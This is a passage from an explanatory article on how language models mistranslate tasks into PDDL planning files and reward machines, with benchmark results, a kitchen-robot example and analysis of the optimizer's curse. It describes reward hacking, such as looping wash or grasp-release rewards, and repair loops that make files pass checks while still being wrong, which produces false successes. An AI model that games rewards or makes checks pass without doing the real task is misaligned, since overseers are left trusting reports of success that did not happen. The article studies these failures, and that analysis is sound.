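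The test ignores object names, so it misses some errors in which the file names the wrong object. Suppose a and b both start on the table and the goal in the description is to have a on b. A file with the goal `(on b a)` counts as equivalent, because swapping the two names turns one problem into the other. The swapped plate and passport in the kitchen example would pass for the same reason. The second step also depends on handwritten rules for each domain, so Planetarium covers only three domains: Blocks World; Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms; and Floor Tile, in which robots paint tiles.

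In the original results, 96.1% of the files written by GPT-4o were valid PDDL and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were equivalent to the reference. The last figure averages three very different scores: 65.5% in Blocks World, 8.8% in Floor Tile and zero in Gripper. Many files failed because the models declared types for the objects in Blocks World and Gripper, an error unrelated to the goal. The domain files they had received did not use types, and accuracy rose sharply when Zuo and colleagues ignored the declarations. The 70-point gap between solvable and correct files therefore overstates how often the models misunderstood the task.

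*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, still quotes Planetarium scores of 24.8% to 34.2% for PDDL written by language models. Newer models do much better on the same benchmark.

### Accepted files that do not match the reference

Rosa and colleagues measured how many wrong files pass a full set of checks. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, both to write the files and as the critic. The model received a correct domain file and a description of the problem, and had up to three attempts, with feedback from the checks after each failure. Most settings had 60 problems, and the prompt contained either no worked example or one from the same domain.

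With one example, the pipeline accepted 35 of the 60 Planetarium files, but 12 of those 35 did not match the reference. Without an example, it accepted 30, and 18 of those did not match.

Rosa and colleagues also tested PDDL 2.1 delivery and planetary rover problems, all of which had a metric. With one example in the prompt, the pipeline accepted 44 of 60 files, but only four matched the reference. They then repeated the experiments with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The table shows the one-example results. Two of GPT-5.5's Planetarium runs timed out, so its percentages there are out of 58.

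| Benchmark and model | Accepted by all checks | Equivalent by the graph test | Same as the reference file, apart from names | Accepted but not the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium, GPT-4.1 mini | 58.3% | 41.7% | 41.7% | 20.0% |
| Planetarium, GPT-5.5 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 91.4% | 8.6% |
| Planetarium, Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| PDDL 2.1, GPT-4.1 mini | 73.3% | No test exists | 6.7% | 66.7% |
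| PDDL 2.1, GPT-5.5 | 96.7% | No test exists | 13.3% | 83.3% |
| PDDL 2.1, Opus 4.7 | 100% | No test exists | 21.7% | 78.3% |

A file can differ from the reference and still describe the same problem. To match, it must have the same objects, starting facts, goal facts and metric, so a single redundant fact makes it fail. Of the 60 Planetarium files that Opus 4.7 wrote without a worked example, 14 differed from the reference, but all 60 were equivalent under the graph test. For GPT-4.1 mini with one example, the two comparisons gave the same score, and its 12 accepted mismatches described different problems from the reference.

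Newer models still make errors that the checks miss. Without a worked example, GPT-5.5 completed 59 Planetarium files and the pipeline accepted all of them, but four were not equivalent to the reference. Repair could not correct those four because no check had reported a fault.

The PDDL 2.1 figures are harder to interpret because there is no equivalence test for them. Opus 4.7 produced 47 accepted files that differed from the reference, and an unknown number of those were wrong. A file may differ in harmless ways or may lack something important, as the rover file did.

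### How reliable was the critic?

Of the five checks, only the critic can detect a wrong goal, so Rosa and colleagues compared its verdicts with their own on 24 files from the GPT-4.1 mini runs. They judged each file against the description, so harmless differences from the reference did not count as errors.

| | Faithful to the description | Not faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Critic accepted | 9 | 3 |
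| Critic rejected | 8 | 4 |

The critic was right in 13 of 24 cases, about as often as a coin toss would be. It missed three of the seven unfaithful files and rejected almost half of the faithful ones. The sample is small, and Rosa and colleagues chose it to include different kinds of output, so these proportions may not hold for all the files.

The critic may have missed some errors because its instructions were to accept any file that passed the automatic checks unless it could identify a definite contradiction or omission. However, it also accepted the rover file, which did have a definite omission.

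False rejections can also do damage, because they send correct files back for repair. In one case, the critic treated a crate as not clear because it was on another crate, although "clear" only means that nothing is on top of the crate in question. On another set of 60 problems, from a benchmark called AutoPlanBench, repair without a worked example raised the share of accepted files from 40.0% to 41.7%, but the share that matched the reference fell from 66.7% to 56.7% over the same attempts.

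Rosa and colleagues did not audit the critic in the runs with newer models, where it accepted nearly every file. On Planetarium, the graph test shows that these acceptances were usually correct, but there is no similar evidence for PDDL 2.1.

### Goals that the vocabulary cannot express

Sometimes a language model should write no goal. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested this with 90 goals, half of which had no correct translation into the domain they came with. Employees of their company wrote the goals, mostly for testing video games. More than half came from people who had never used PDDL and could not see the domain files.

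Several kinds of request could not be expressed. "Eliminate a bot with a shotgun" came from a shooting game whose domain file covers weapons, ammunition and health. The final state might show that the bot is dead and the player owns a shotgun, but not that the shotgun killed the bot. "Eliminate two bots within a 10 seconds time interval" needs a clock. "Verify you can't shoot when there is no ammo" is a claim about everything the player might try, so reaching one particular state cannot verify it. Another such request was "build an army of 5 tanks", whose writer deliberately left the type of tank unclear.

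If a model replaces the ten-second request with a goal of eliminating two bots, the planner will find a way to do it. The game will run, the bots will die and every automatic check will pass, but the success will be false because no one will have checked the time limit.

Each model received a prompt with a warning that a goal might be inexpressible, possible reasons, and an instruction to explain briefly in such cases. The table gives results for six models from 2025. A false positive is a PDDL goal written for an inexpressible request, and a false negative is a refusal to translate an expressible one.

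| Model | Correct | False positives, out of 45 | False negatives, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 4 | 2 |
| o3 | 93% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93% | 3 | 3 |

Claude Opus 4 also gave one answer with invalid syntax. Apart from all these errors, each model mistranslated at most two of the 45 expressible goals. The models were more likely to invent a goal for an impossible request than to mistranslate a possible one.

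These rates depend on the prompt. An earlier version produced many more false positives, which Balyo and colleagues reduced by adding the reasons why a goal might be inexpressible. If the prompt allows only PDDL output, the model cannot report that a goal is inexpressible. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes another planning assistant, whose goal translator must answer "UNSUPPORTED" if the available predicates and objects cannot express a request. The researchers switched the translator off in their user study, so the study does not show how well this works.

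Balyo and colleagues did not test whether models notice everything that a goal leaves out. They classed "Collect 40000 resources as fast as possible" as expressible, although the models could only write a goal clause, which cannot express speed. They also did not check the explanations for refusals, so a model that refused for the wrong reason could still get credit.

### Why the error rates differ

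Full-size models from 2025 scored at least 92% in this experiment, while GPT-4.1 mini wrote equivalent Planetarium files only 41.7% of the time, even with an example. Model size accounts for some of the difference, but the tasks also differed in how much the models had to write. Balyo and colleagues took the starting state from the game and asked the models only for the goal. In the classical problems for which Rosa and colleagues had an equivalence test, an average file contained 13 starting facts and about five goal facts. If a model got each fact right 97% of the time, independently, it would get all five goal facts right in 86% of files, but all 18 facts right in only 58%.

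The two studies also scored answers differently. Half of the goals in the game study were inexpressible and required only a refusal. For the others, an expert reviewed any answer that did not match a reference and accepted it if the meaning was right. Rosa and colleagues included no inexpressible goals, and their prompt required the model to output PDDL without any explanation.

The descriptions used by Rosa and colleagues should have been easier to translate than the informal requests in the game study, because they mostly followed the structure of the PDDL closely. Huang and Zhang found that GPT models did worse as descriptions became more natural, although their models also had to write the domain file. The informal wording therefore cannot explain the game study's higher scores.

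Some researchers test the resulting plan in the correct version of the task instead of comparing files. *Unifying Inference-Time Planning Language Generation* (Kagitha, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports this score separately from syntactic accuracy. Laule and colleagues run each plan in a simulator that the language model cannot see, and PDDLCoder succeeded on 89.6% of 106 problems. Such a test rejects plans that ignore part of the true goal without penalizing harmless differences in the file.

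A wrong goal can still pass the test if the planner happens to choose a good plan. Only 6 of the 48 shortest plans for the owner's earlier goal, "nothing is on the table", were harmless, so a planner choosing among them at random would pass one time in eight. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports a 100% success rate for GPT-5.4 on three of four sets of planning problems, but this is also a score for plans, so it does not show how often the written goals were faithful.

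GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 appear to be the newest models with published results on whether the problem file is correct. Their near-perfect Planetarium scores come from small problems with precise descriptions and a correct domain file. Nobody seems to have tested these or any later models on a set of inexpressible goals like the game testers' set.

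## Action descriptions with missing preconditions and effects

A problem file can match the owner's request exactly and still lead to the wrong behaviour if the domain file misdescribes the robot's actions. A mistake in the preconditions or effects can change which plan the planner ranks best.

Suppose the owner again wants the mug and the plate in the cupboard, the passport in the drawer and as little battery used as possible. This time the goal also says that the mug and the plate must not be broken. The robot has four actions. Here is a correct description of them, slightly abbreviated, with the battery cost of each after the semicolon:

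```
(:action open-up                      ; 2 units
  :parameters (?p - place)
  :effect (open ?p))
(:action carry                        ; 4 units
  :parameters (?x - item ?p - place)
  :precondition (and (on-table ?x) (open ?p))
  :effect (and (in ?x ?p) (not (on-table ?x))))
(:action toss                         ; 1 unit
  :parameters (?x - item)
  :precondition (and (on-table ?x) (open cupboard))
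  :effect (and (in ?x cupboard) (not (on-table ?x))
               (when (fragile ?x) (broken ?x))))
(:action wash                         ; 3 units
  :parameters (?x - item)
  :effect (clean ?x))
```

The cupboard and the drawer start shut. The starting state lists the mug and the plate as fragile and clean. Tossing is reserved for tea towels, so the plan with the lowest total opens the cupboard and the drawer and carries all three items, for 2 + 2 + 3 × 4 = 16 units.

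### Four mistakes with a correct goal

Each row of the table changes one line of this file and leaves the goal alone.

| Mistake | Line in the flawed file | Cheapest plan in the flawed file | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | `carry` has `:precondition (on-table ?x)` | Carry all three items: 12 units | The robot pushes the mug against a shut cupboard door |
| Extra precondition | `carry` has `:precondition (and (on-table ?x) (open ?p) (clean ?x))` | Wash the passport, then follow the correct plan: 19 units | The passport goes into the drawer soaking wet |
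| Wrong effect | `open-up` has `:effect (forall (?q - place) (open ?q))` | Open either the cupboard or the drawer, then carry everything: 14 units | The robot tries to put something into a place that is still shut |
| Omitted side effect | `toss` has `:effect (and (in ?x cupboard) (not (on-table ?x)))` | Open both, toss the mug and the plate, carry the passport: 10 units | The mug and the plate smash |

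The passport is not listed as clean, so the planner treats it as not clean. It then adds a washing step to meet the precondition that the object be clean. That precondition would be sensible if the robot handled only crockery.

A camera check that every item is in its place would expose the two mistakes about shut doors. It would pass the wet passport and might pass the pieces of the mug, which would be false successes. The clause `(not (broken mug))` does not protect the mug in the last row, because no action in that file lists breaking something as an effect. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) describe the same problem in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*. If a model wrongly rules out some harm, a plan can cause that harm even when the goal forbids it.

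### Why the cheapest plan tends to contain the mistake

Three of the four mistakes bring the cost of the best plan below 16 units. No plan that works in the correct file costs less than 16, so in those cases every lowest-cost plan depends on the mistake. Errors that make an action seem more costly than it is often do no harm. If the file overstated the cost of washing, for example, the robot would behave as before, because the correct plan includes no washing.

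Search therefore makes rare errors in action descriptions common in plans. Suppose a robot has 20 actions that could each help with a task, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly looking like the lowest-cost way to do it. An action picked at random would be flawed 5% of the time. But the chance that at least one of the 20 is flawed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and a planner that minimizes cost will then choose a flawed one.

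Decision analysts call a related effect the optimizer's curse. In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that when people choose the option with the highest estimated value, its real value is on average lower than the estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. In their illustration, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85 with these three options, 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with 100.

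*Search or Scoring?* (2026) states the curse for planners that minimize cost using a learned model of the world. Let the estimated cost of a plan a be its real cost plus an error:

c(a) = c_real(a) + ε(a)

If the errors average zero and are independent of the real costs, and the planner executes the plan â with the lowest estimate, then

E[c(â)] ≤ min c_real ≤ E[c_real(â)]

The left-hand inequality holds because the average of a minimum cannot exceed the minimum of the averages. The right-hand one holds because no plan's real cost is below the true minimum. The gap between the real cost of the chosen plan and the true minimum averages at most 2σ√(2 log N), where N is the number of plans compared and σ is the scale of the errors. Going from 100 candidate plans to 10,000 raises this limit by 41%. An error that affects every candidate equally does not change which plan is chosen. If the real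 cost of opening the drawer is 3 units instead of 2, the cost of every plan that puts the passport away rises by one unit.

Unlike this kind of noise, mistakes in a domain file need not average out to zero, and a single wrong line affects every plan that uses the action. In a 2007 correction to some of their simulation results, Smith and Winkler confirmed that disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart, since small errors then seldom change the choice. But a missing precondition can make an impossible plan look possible, and an error of that kind is usually large.

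Most of the evidence that harder search makes matters worse comes from learned models. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "planner overfitting" for behaviour that exploits a model's errors, and reduces it by restricting the plans the agent considers. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) tested planners that score their options with a network trained on human preferences. Searching harder lowered the true return on every task except opening a window. With a perfect scorer, harder search maintained or improved the return on all but one task.

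Ordinary tests of the scorer did little to reveal its errors on the planner's proposals. In a drawer task, one scorer was 88% accurate on held-out data, but its scores for the plans the planner proposed had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true scores. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, offers a possible reason. It argues that optimization leads a planner towards options whose value the model overestimates, typically ones that its training data did not cover.

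There is one small direct test for PDDL, in *LODGE* (Kienle, Arenz and colleagues, 2025). Its language model writes the domain file and usually proposes the plan as well. The system avoids relying on a classical planner, partly because such a planner can exploit flaws in the file. With GPT-4.1 mini, the system solved 20 of 21 delivery tasks when the language model planned alone, and 15 when it also received the classical planner's plans. When the prompt included a description of the domain, it solved 11 without those plans and 12 with them. The weaker GPT-4o mini did better with the planner's help, both with and without the description, so the risk of a planner exploiting a bad file has to be weighed against the language model's own planning mistakes.

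### Comparing domain files by exchanging plans

Researchers measure how often a language model gets the actions wrong by comparing its domain file with a reference. The simpler method counts matching preconditions and effects. The usual score, F1, combines the share of the model's conditions that are in the reference with the share of the reference's conditions that the model included. F1 penalizes harmless differences and gives a missing `(open ?p)` no more weight than a redundant condition.

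The alternative is to exchange plans. A planner produces plans from each file, and a validator checks whether they also work in the other. If each file's plan works in both, the files agree on that problem. If the reference plan works in the generated file but the generated plan fails in the reference file, the generated file is over-permissive, as the 12-unit plan that ignores the doors would show. If the generated plan works in the reference file but the reference plan fails in the generated file, the generated file is over-restrictive, as with the plan that washes the passport.

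Two files can agree on a sample of plans without being equivalent, and the comparison cannot reveal an omission that the reference shares. If the reference also had no predicate for broken things, the plan that smashes the crockery would be valid under both files.

*ALPSBench* (Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 24 new domains, written by hand so that language models could not have memorized them. It tested nine models, including GPT-5 mini, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model received descriptions of a domain and its predicates and had to write the actions. On the 16 easy and medium domains, the planner generated up to 100 plans from each of two problem files, and every plan had to work in both directions. GPT-5 mini did best, passing on 5 of the 16 domains, although in some settings every file it wrote was valid PDDL.

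For the eight hard domains, which used features such as conditional effects, Tantakoun and colleagues compared one plan per file on four problems per domain. The best-matching model, gpt-oss-120b, agreed with the reference on 34.4% of problems. Across the nine models, the most common discrepancy was an over-permissive file, often because the model had left out preconditions. A cost-minimizing planner is more likely to use these errors than any other kind.

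Language models also have trouble identifying missing predicates. In a second part of the benchmark, Tantakoun and colleagues altered single actions and asked the models to name the predicate at fault. Without worked examples, the models averaged 54.9% when the fault was an added predicate and 44.5% when it was a missing one. Two worked examples almost closed this gap. On yes-or-no questions without examples, the models missed 50 of 432 faulty actions and wrongly flagged 189 of 648 correct ones, so an automatic reviewer with the same error rates would send many correct actions back for repair.

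*Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models* (Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu, 2026) reports similar results from a larger comparison of nine models from 2025 on about 100 existing domains. In the pipeline that wrote one action at a time, 64.9% of files were valid at first and 93.3% after up to three rounds of correction. After correction, the average F1 score was 64.1 for preconditions and 69.8 for effects. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 99% valid files, but its F1 score for preconditions was only 69.4. Tantakoun and colleagues suggest that preconditions are harder because descriptions usually state what an action does and leave its requirements implicit.

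Results for complete plans are better. In the test by Laule and colleagues, PDDLCoder solved 89.6% of the problems, while an earlier system, NL2Plan, solved 45.3% with the same language model, DeepSeek v4 Flash. None of PDDLCoder's 11 failures involved an invalid file. In two, the planner found no plan, and in the other nine it found a plan that did not work in the true version of the task. A file with a missing precondition can pass by luck, as can one with a wrong goal, and Laule and colleagues do not claim that the successful files were equivalent to the originals.

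### Does repair reward files that merely work?

Most of these systems repair their files in a loop, as systems that write only problem files do. Here too, the loop may reward any change that lets the planner find a plan. In a domain file, it could reward deleting `(open ?p)` from an action's preconditions, which removes the need to open anything.

Laule and colleagues ran PDDLCoder with some of its tools removed, which provides a partial test. Each row covers the same 106 problems.

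| Tools available | Invalid file | No plan found | Plan fails in the true task | Plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File editing only | 12 | 7 | 19 | 68 |
| Editing, with parser and planner feedback | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
| The same, with a review of the plan | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |

Feedback from the parser and planner cut the number of visible failures from 19 to 5. Successes rose by only five, while plans that looked fine but failed in the true task rose by nine. Each version ran only once, so some of the difference may be chance, but the results fit the worry that many of the files that became solvable were still wrong.

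The plan review made a much larger difference. A language model reads the original description and the plan, but not the PDDL, and looks for actions that make no sense. In one domain, a robot sorts rings on pegs, and the generated files often let it take a ring from underneath another. The description never mentioned that only the top ring can be taken, but the reviewer could infer it. Without the review, the success rate in that domain fell from 93.3% to 40%.

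Repair can also damage a file directly. In the pipeline benchmark, the correction prompt contained the faulty PDDL and the error message but not the original description, and Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu report that the files diverged from that description. When they had Gemini 2.5 Pro review actions written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, it suggested changes to 81% of them and often removed predicates that the actions needed. The share of valid files rose from 95% to 97%, but the F1 score for preconditions fell from 65.9 to 55.2.

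By contrast, Kagitha, Zhu and Zhang (2025) scored plans against the true task in *Addressing the Challenges of Planning Language Generation* and found that revision with feedback from a solver and a plan validator roughly doubled accuracy for Qwen-3 32B, an open model. Three rounds of revision did about as well as making four independent attempts and counting a success if any was correct. They also found that forcing another model to follow PDDL's grammar as it wrote removed every syntax error, but 98% of its files were still wrong in meaning.

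Feedback therefore seems most useful when it contains information about the task that the file lacks. In *LAPI(S)2*, Musumeci, Drid and colleagues (2026) obtained such feedback by running plans in the correct version of each domain. They also instructed the language model not to change the starting state, to keep it from avoiding an error by making the start easier. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, all 140 final plans passed validation against the generated files, but only 73% worked in the correct domains. The share ranged from 35% in Storage to 90% in three other domains.

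Musumeci and colleagues report that no system without this feedback produced a plan that worked in the correct domains, even when frontier models planned directly. This result is hard to reconcile with Gemini 3.1 Pro's strong planning results when it received PDDL, though mismatched action formats may partly explain the failures.

### The fridge door

LODGE, the system by Kienle and colleagues, shows how feedback from a simulator can supply a missing precondition. A household robot has to fetch a potato from a fridge. The language model writes an action called `pick_up_object` that requires the robot to be at the fridge, the potato to be inside and the robot's hand to be empty. It says nothing about the door. The system then does the following:

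1. It matches the action to an existing skill for picking up objects.
2. It checks that the action's preconditions hold in the simulator, and runs the skill.
3. The skill stops with the message that the fridge door is not open.
4. A language model receives this message and the history of the plan, and decides whether to correct the action or to implement it with more than one skill.
5. It chooses to correct the action, and adds the line `(imply (openable ?loc) (is-open ?loc))`.

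The new line requires any location that can be opened to be open before the robot picks anything up there, so it covers cabinets and drawers as well as the fridge. The goal and the starting state are unchanged, but the robot now has to open the door first. This repair makes the file stricter and more accurate, unlike one that deletes a requirement to get a plan.

It works because the error was in the action description and not in the skill. The prompt tells the language model that the simulation and skills are "correct and unchangeable", so it must attribute every failure to the planning model. If a badly trained gripper keeps dropping plates, the language model might add a precondition that excludes plates. The planning model would then describe what the robot can currently do, but would record a fault in the gripper as a rule about plates, and the planner might choose a worse way to move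 them.

The skill in this example also returned an error that identified the exact problem. General-purpose movements often finish without an error even when they achieve nothing, so LODGE compares the state after each skill with the effects listed in the domain file. It can do this only for predicates that came with a detector. For predicates that the language model generates, LODGE relies on the model to identify its own bad definitions.

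In tests with GPT-4.1 mini, LODGE's domain files for household tasks averaged 0.8 precondition errors and 0.2 effect errors per task. An earlier method, run without the human corrections it was designed to use, averaged 7.3 and 1.3. LODGE still solved only 13 of 24 household tasks, the same number as a language model that revised its plans using the simulator and wrote no domain file.

### Planning to limit side effects

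Even an accurate file allows plans that satisfy the goal but cause unnecessary damage. Suppose the owner specifies where the three items should go but forgets to forbid breaking them. The file records that tossing breaks fragile things, but the planner still chooses the 10-unit plan over the 16-unit one.

In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) propose ways to use the information in the file. The simplest is to choose the plan with the fewest side effects, where a side effect is any fact that becomes true without being in the goal, or that stops being true. This definition includes harmless changes, so the careful plan has five side effects: three items are no longer on the table, and the cupboard and the drawer are open. The tossing plan has the same five and two broken items, so the robot carries everything.

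Counting facts treats a broken plate and an open drawer as equally bad. Klassen and colleagues therefore also consider what other people or agents may want to do afterwards. Let H be a set of pairs ⟨Ĝ, i⟩, each a goal Ĝ that agent i can achieve before the robot acts. The robot looks for a plan π that achieves its own goal and minimizes

Σ w(Ĝ, i) · 𝟙[agent i can no longer achieve Ĝ after π]

The sum runs over all pairs in H. The indicator 𝟙 is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight of each goal. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the next person in the kitchen wants tea from the mug and a 30% chance that they want toast on the plate. With those probabilities as weights, tossing both items scores 0.9 and carrying them scores 0. Klassen and colleagues convert such problems into ordinary planning problems with costs, which existing planners can solve.

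In the main example from Klassen and colleagues, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals cannot cross the oil. The direct route blocks all three goals that a beaver and a raccoon might have. The truck can clean up to three squares, and a plan that includes this cleaning blocks only one goal. Under this plan the raccoon can still reach a fountain, but not by its original route. The paper defines a separate score for spoiling another agent's existing plan, and by that measure the truck still does harm in two cases.

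These methods need symbols for whatever the robot might harm. If the kitchen file had no predicate `broken`, the careful plan and the tossing plan would each have five side effects, and the planner would choose the one with the lower action cost. The score based on other people's goals would not help either, because in the model the next person could still drink from the mug. Klassen and colleagues added the oil to their domain by hand, and they note that planning domains often lack the symbols to represent side effects.

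Forbidding a particular harm has the same limit. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies planners that must keep a formula false at every step. This can rule out temporary harm, such as leaving the passport in the sink and removing it later, which a comparison of the first and last states would miss. But someone still has to write the formula, and it can use only the predicates in the file.

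According to Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, practical limits on precise modelling make incomplete models inevitable. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* suggests that models learned from data could help if they had much larger vocabularies, because a planner could then take account of changes that the person writing the goal never thought of. The learning method would have to keep predicates that are irrelevant to the task. The experiments with the truck used no learned models.

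The same paper discusses having a planner produce several different plans and letting a person choose among them, which does not require the missing symbol. Someone who sees "toss the mug into the cupboard" will probably reject it, even if the file has no predicate for broken things. But reading plans takes time, and people may not be available to check every one.

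## Reward machines that encode the wrong task

A robot that learns from a reward machine does not need a domain file, because it finds out by trial and error what its movements do. But the reward machine can reward the wrong behaviour even if the labelling function detects every symbol correctly. The kitchen examples in this section assume correct detection.

Suppose the owner wants the robot to wash a mug and then put it in the cupboard without breaking it. A correct reward machine has a state u₀ for the dirty mug, a state u₁ for the clean mug, an accepting state and a rejecting state:

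```
u0        -- washed and not broken --> u1      reward 0
u1        -- stored and not broken --> accept  reward 1
u0 or u1  -- broken ----------------> reject   reward 0
otherwise    stay in the same state            reward 0
```

The robot needs three steps to take the mug to the sink and wash it, and three more to carry it to the cupboard.

| Step | Label | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
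| 1 | {} | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| 2 | {} | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| 3 | {washed} | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | {} | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 5 | {} | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 6 | {stored} | u₁ → accept | 1 |

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward on step t is multiplied by 0.9ᵗ⁻¹, so this run has a return of 0.9⁵ = 0.590. The robot could save two steps by tossing the clean mug into the cupboard, but that would break the mug and end the episode with no reward.

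### Four faulty machines

Each row of the next table changes one thing about the machine. The labels stay correct throughout.

| Change to the machine | Policy with the highest return | Its return | Return for doing the job properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| `broken` left out | Wash the mug and toss it into the cupboard | 0.729 | 0.590 |
| A reward of 0.2 for every wash | Wash the mug, dirty it and wash it again, forever | 0.853 | 0.752 |
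| `washed` and `stored` accepted in either order | Put the dirty mug in the cupboard, take it out and wash it | 0.656 | 0.590 |
| A cost of 0.2 per step, but no penalty for `broken` | Drop the mug at once | −0.200 | −0.347 |

The reward for washing causes trouble because the designer has also added a sensible transition from u₁ back to u₀ for when the mug gets dirty again. If dirtying the mug takes one step and washing it takes another, the robot can collect 0.2 on steps 3, 5, 7 and so on:

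0.2 × (0.9² + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁶ + …) = 0.2 × 0.81 / 0.19 = 0.853

Washing once and finishing the job returns only 0.2 × 0.9² + 0.9⁵ = 0.752.

In the machine without an order constraint, the robot benefits from putting the dirty mug in the cupboard first, because the cupboard is only two steps from the table. It then takes three steps to carry the mug to the sink and wash it. Both symbols have now occurred, so the episode ends with the mug in the sink. This run and the one with the smashed mug both end in the accepting state, so the log would record two false successes.

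The last row has a safety rule, but the agent gets a higher return by breaking it, because that stops the step penalties. Penalizing a broken mug by more than 0.147, the difference between the two returns, would fix this. In a larger kitchen, where the job took 12 steps, the penalty would have to be above 0.92, so a value that works in one home may fail in another.

Some tasks have no correct reward machine, because ordinary reward machines can express only regular languages, the patterns that an automaton with a fixed number of states can recognize. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) points out that this rules out tasks that require counting. "Put back as many mugs as you took out" needs a separate state for each possible number of mugs, so any finite machine gets it wrong once there are enough mugs. The paper instead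 bases rewards on a language with built-in memory.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers add intermediate rewards because a robot that receives nothing until the mug is in the cupboard may take a very long time to get there by chance. Potential-based shaping provides such rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each machine state u a number Φ(u), called its potential, and adds γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) to the reward whenever the machine goes from u to u′, including when it stays where it is. Over an episode of T steps, nearly everything cancels:

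Σ γᵗ [γΦ(uₜ₊₁) − Φ(uₜ)] = γᵀΦ(u_T) − Φ(u₀)

The sum runs from t = 0 to T − 1. If every state that ends an episode has a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(u₀) whatever the robot does. In an endless episode, γᵀ approaches 0, so the total is the same. All policies gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking does not change. Parac and colleagues, who use this form of shaping, credit the result to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell.

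For the mug, let Φ(u₁) be 0.5 and every other potential 0. The first wash now gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 on step 3, which discounts to 0.9² × 0.45 = 0.3645 at the start. Dirtying the mug on step 4 gives a reward of −0.5, which discounts to 0.9³ × (−0.5) = −0.3645, so the loop's total return is zero. Doing the job properly still returns 0.590.

Other bonuses have no such guarantee. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) lists one common scheme that gives a reward of 1 for each transition to a new machine state. If a machine has one route to success with two transitions and another with four, this scheme can make the agent prefer the longer one.

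The potential at the end of an episode also matters. Parac and colleagues set each state's potential to the number of machine states minus the shortest distance to the accepting state. In their coffee task, the accepting state has a potential of 4, so an agent that succeeds on step T is left with an extra 4γᵀ after the cancellation. This favours finishing sooner, which people usually want, but it can change how the agent trades speed against the risk of failure.

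### Machines written by language models

Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, had GPT-4o write reward machines for games and simulated robot arms. Their system works as follows:

1. A generator model reads a description of the task and the environment and writes the machine's states, transitions and rewards.
2. A critic model looks for missing edge cases, unpenalized setbacks and rewards that an agent could exploit. The generator revises the machine, and the two repeat this for several rounds.
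3. The language model writes a labelling function for each symbol as a short Python program. For example, `has_key` returns true if the agent is carrying an object of type "key". A critic reviews this code too.
4. The model describes each machine state in words, such as "pick up a blue key". The policy receives a numerical encoding of the description, so it can reuse what it has learned when a similar subtask comes up.

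A person can take the critic's place in any round. Castanver and colleagues needed a person to do this in three of the seven sets of tasks they list. In one, the reward machine had no transition for an agent that picks up a key and then drops it. In another, the rewards were too sparse. In the third, which used robot arms, the rewards encouraged the agent to grasp an object and leave it where it was.

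Agents trained with the machines earned nearly the maximum reward in three long puzzles involving keys and locked doors, while the other methods made no progress. They also learned to gather wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond in a Minecraft-like world, where an agent without the machine made almost no progress.

These results say less about whether the machines were correct, because the agents received the environment's own reward for completing the task as well as the machine's. The true goal was therefore part of the training signal even when the machine described it badly. The paper prints the machines, and several have faults:

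- In a puzzle called UnlockToUnlock, the machine has a reward of 0.3 for entering the last room and 1 for picking up the ball. Entering the room ends the machine's task, so an agent that has to go in to reach the ball can never collect the larger reward.
- KeyCorridor has no transition for a dropped key, the same omission that a person had corrected in another puzzle.
- The Minecraft machine attaches its rewards for stone, iron and diamond to transitions that do not exist. This may be a printing error.

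Castanver and colleagues argue that their reward machines preserve the best policy because no cycle has a positive total reward and the final reward is larger than anything the agent can collect without finishing. These conditions are looser than those for potential-based shaping, and an intermediate reward could still make a detour worthwhile.

The printed machine for the robot arms does not meet those conditions. It gives 0.2 for approaching the object and 0.4 for grasping it. Letting go subtracts 0.4 and returns the machine to its initial state, where the arm can earn the 0.2 for approaching again. Each round of grasping and releasing therefore gains 0.2. Ignoring discounting, 15 rounds earn 3.0, while completing the task in the usual order earns 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.9. A person had already adjusted this machine's rewards. The trained arms still had high success rates on most tasks,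 so they evidently did not settle into the loop on those tasks.

For another 1,000 tasks, Castanver and colleagues had open models write the reward machines and a different language model judge them. Larger models scored better, but nobody compared the language model's judgments with a person's.

### Temporal logic and rules that never apply

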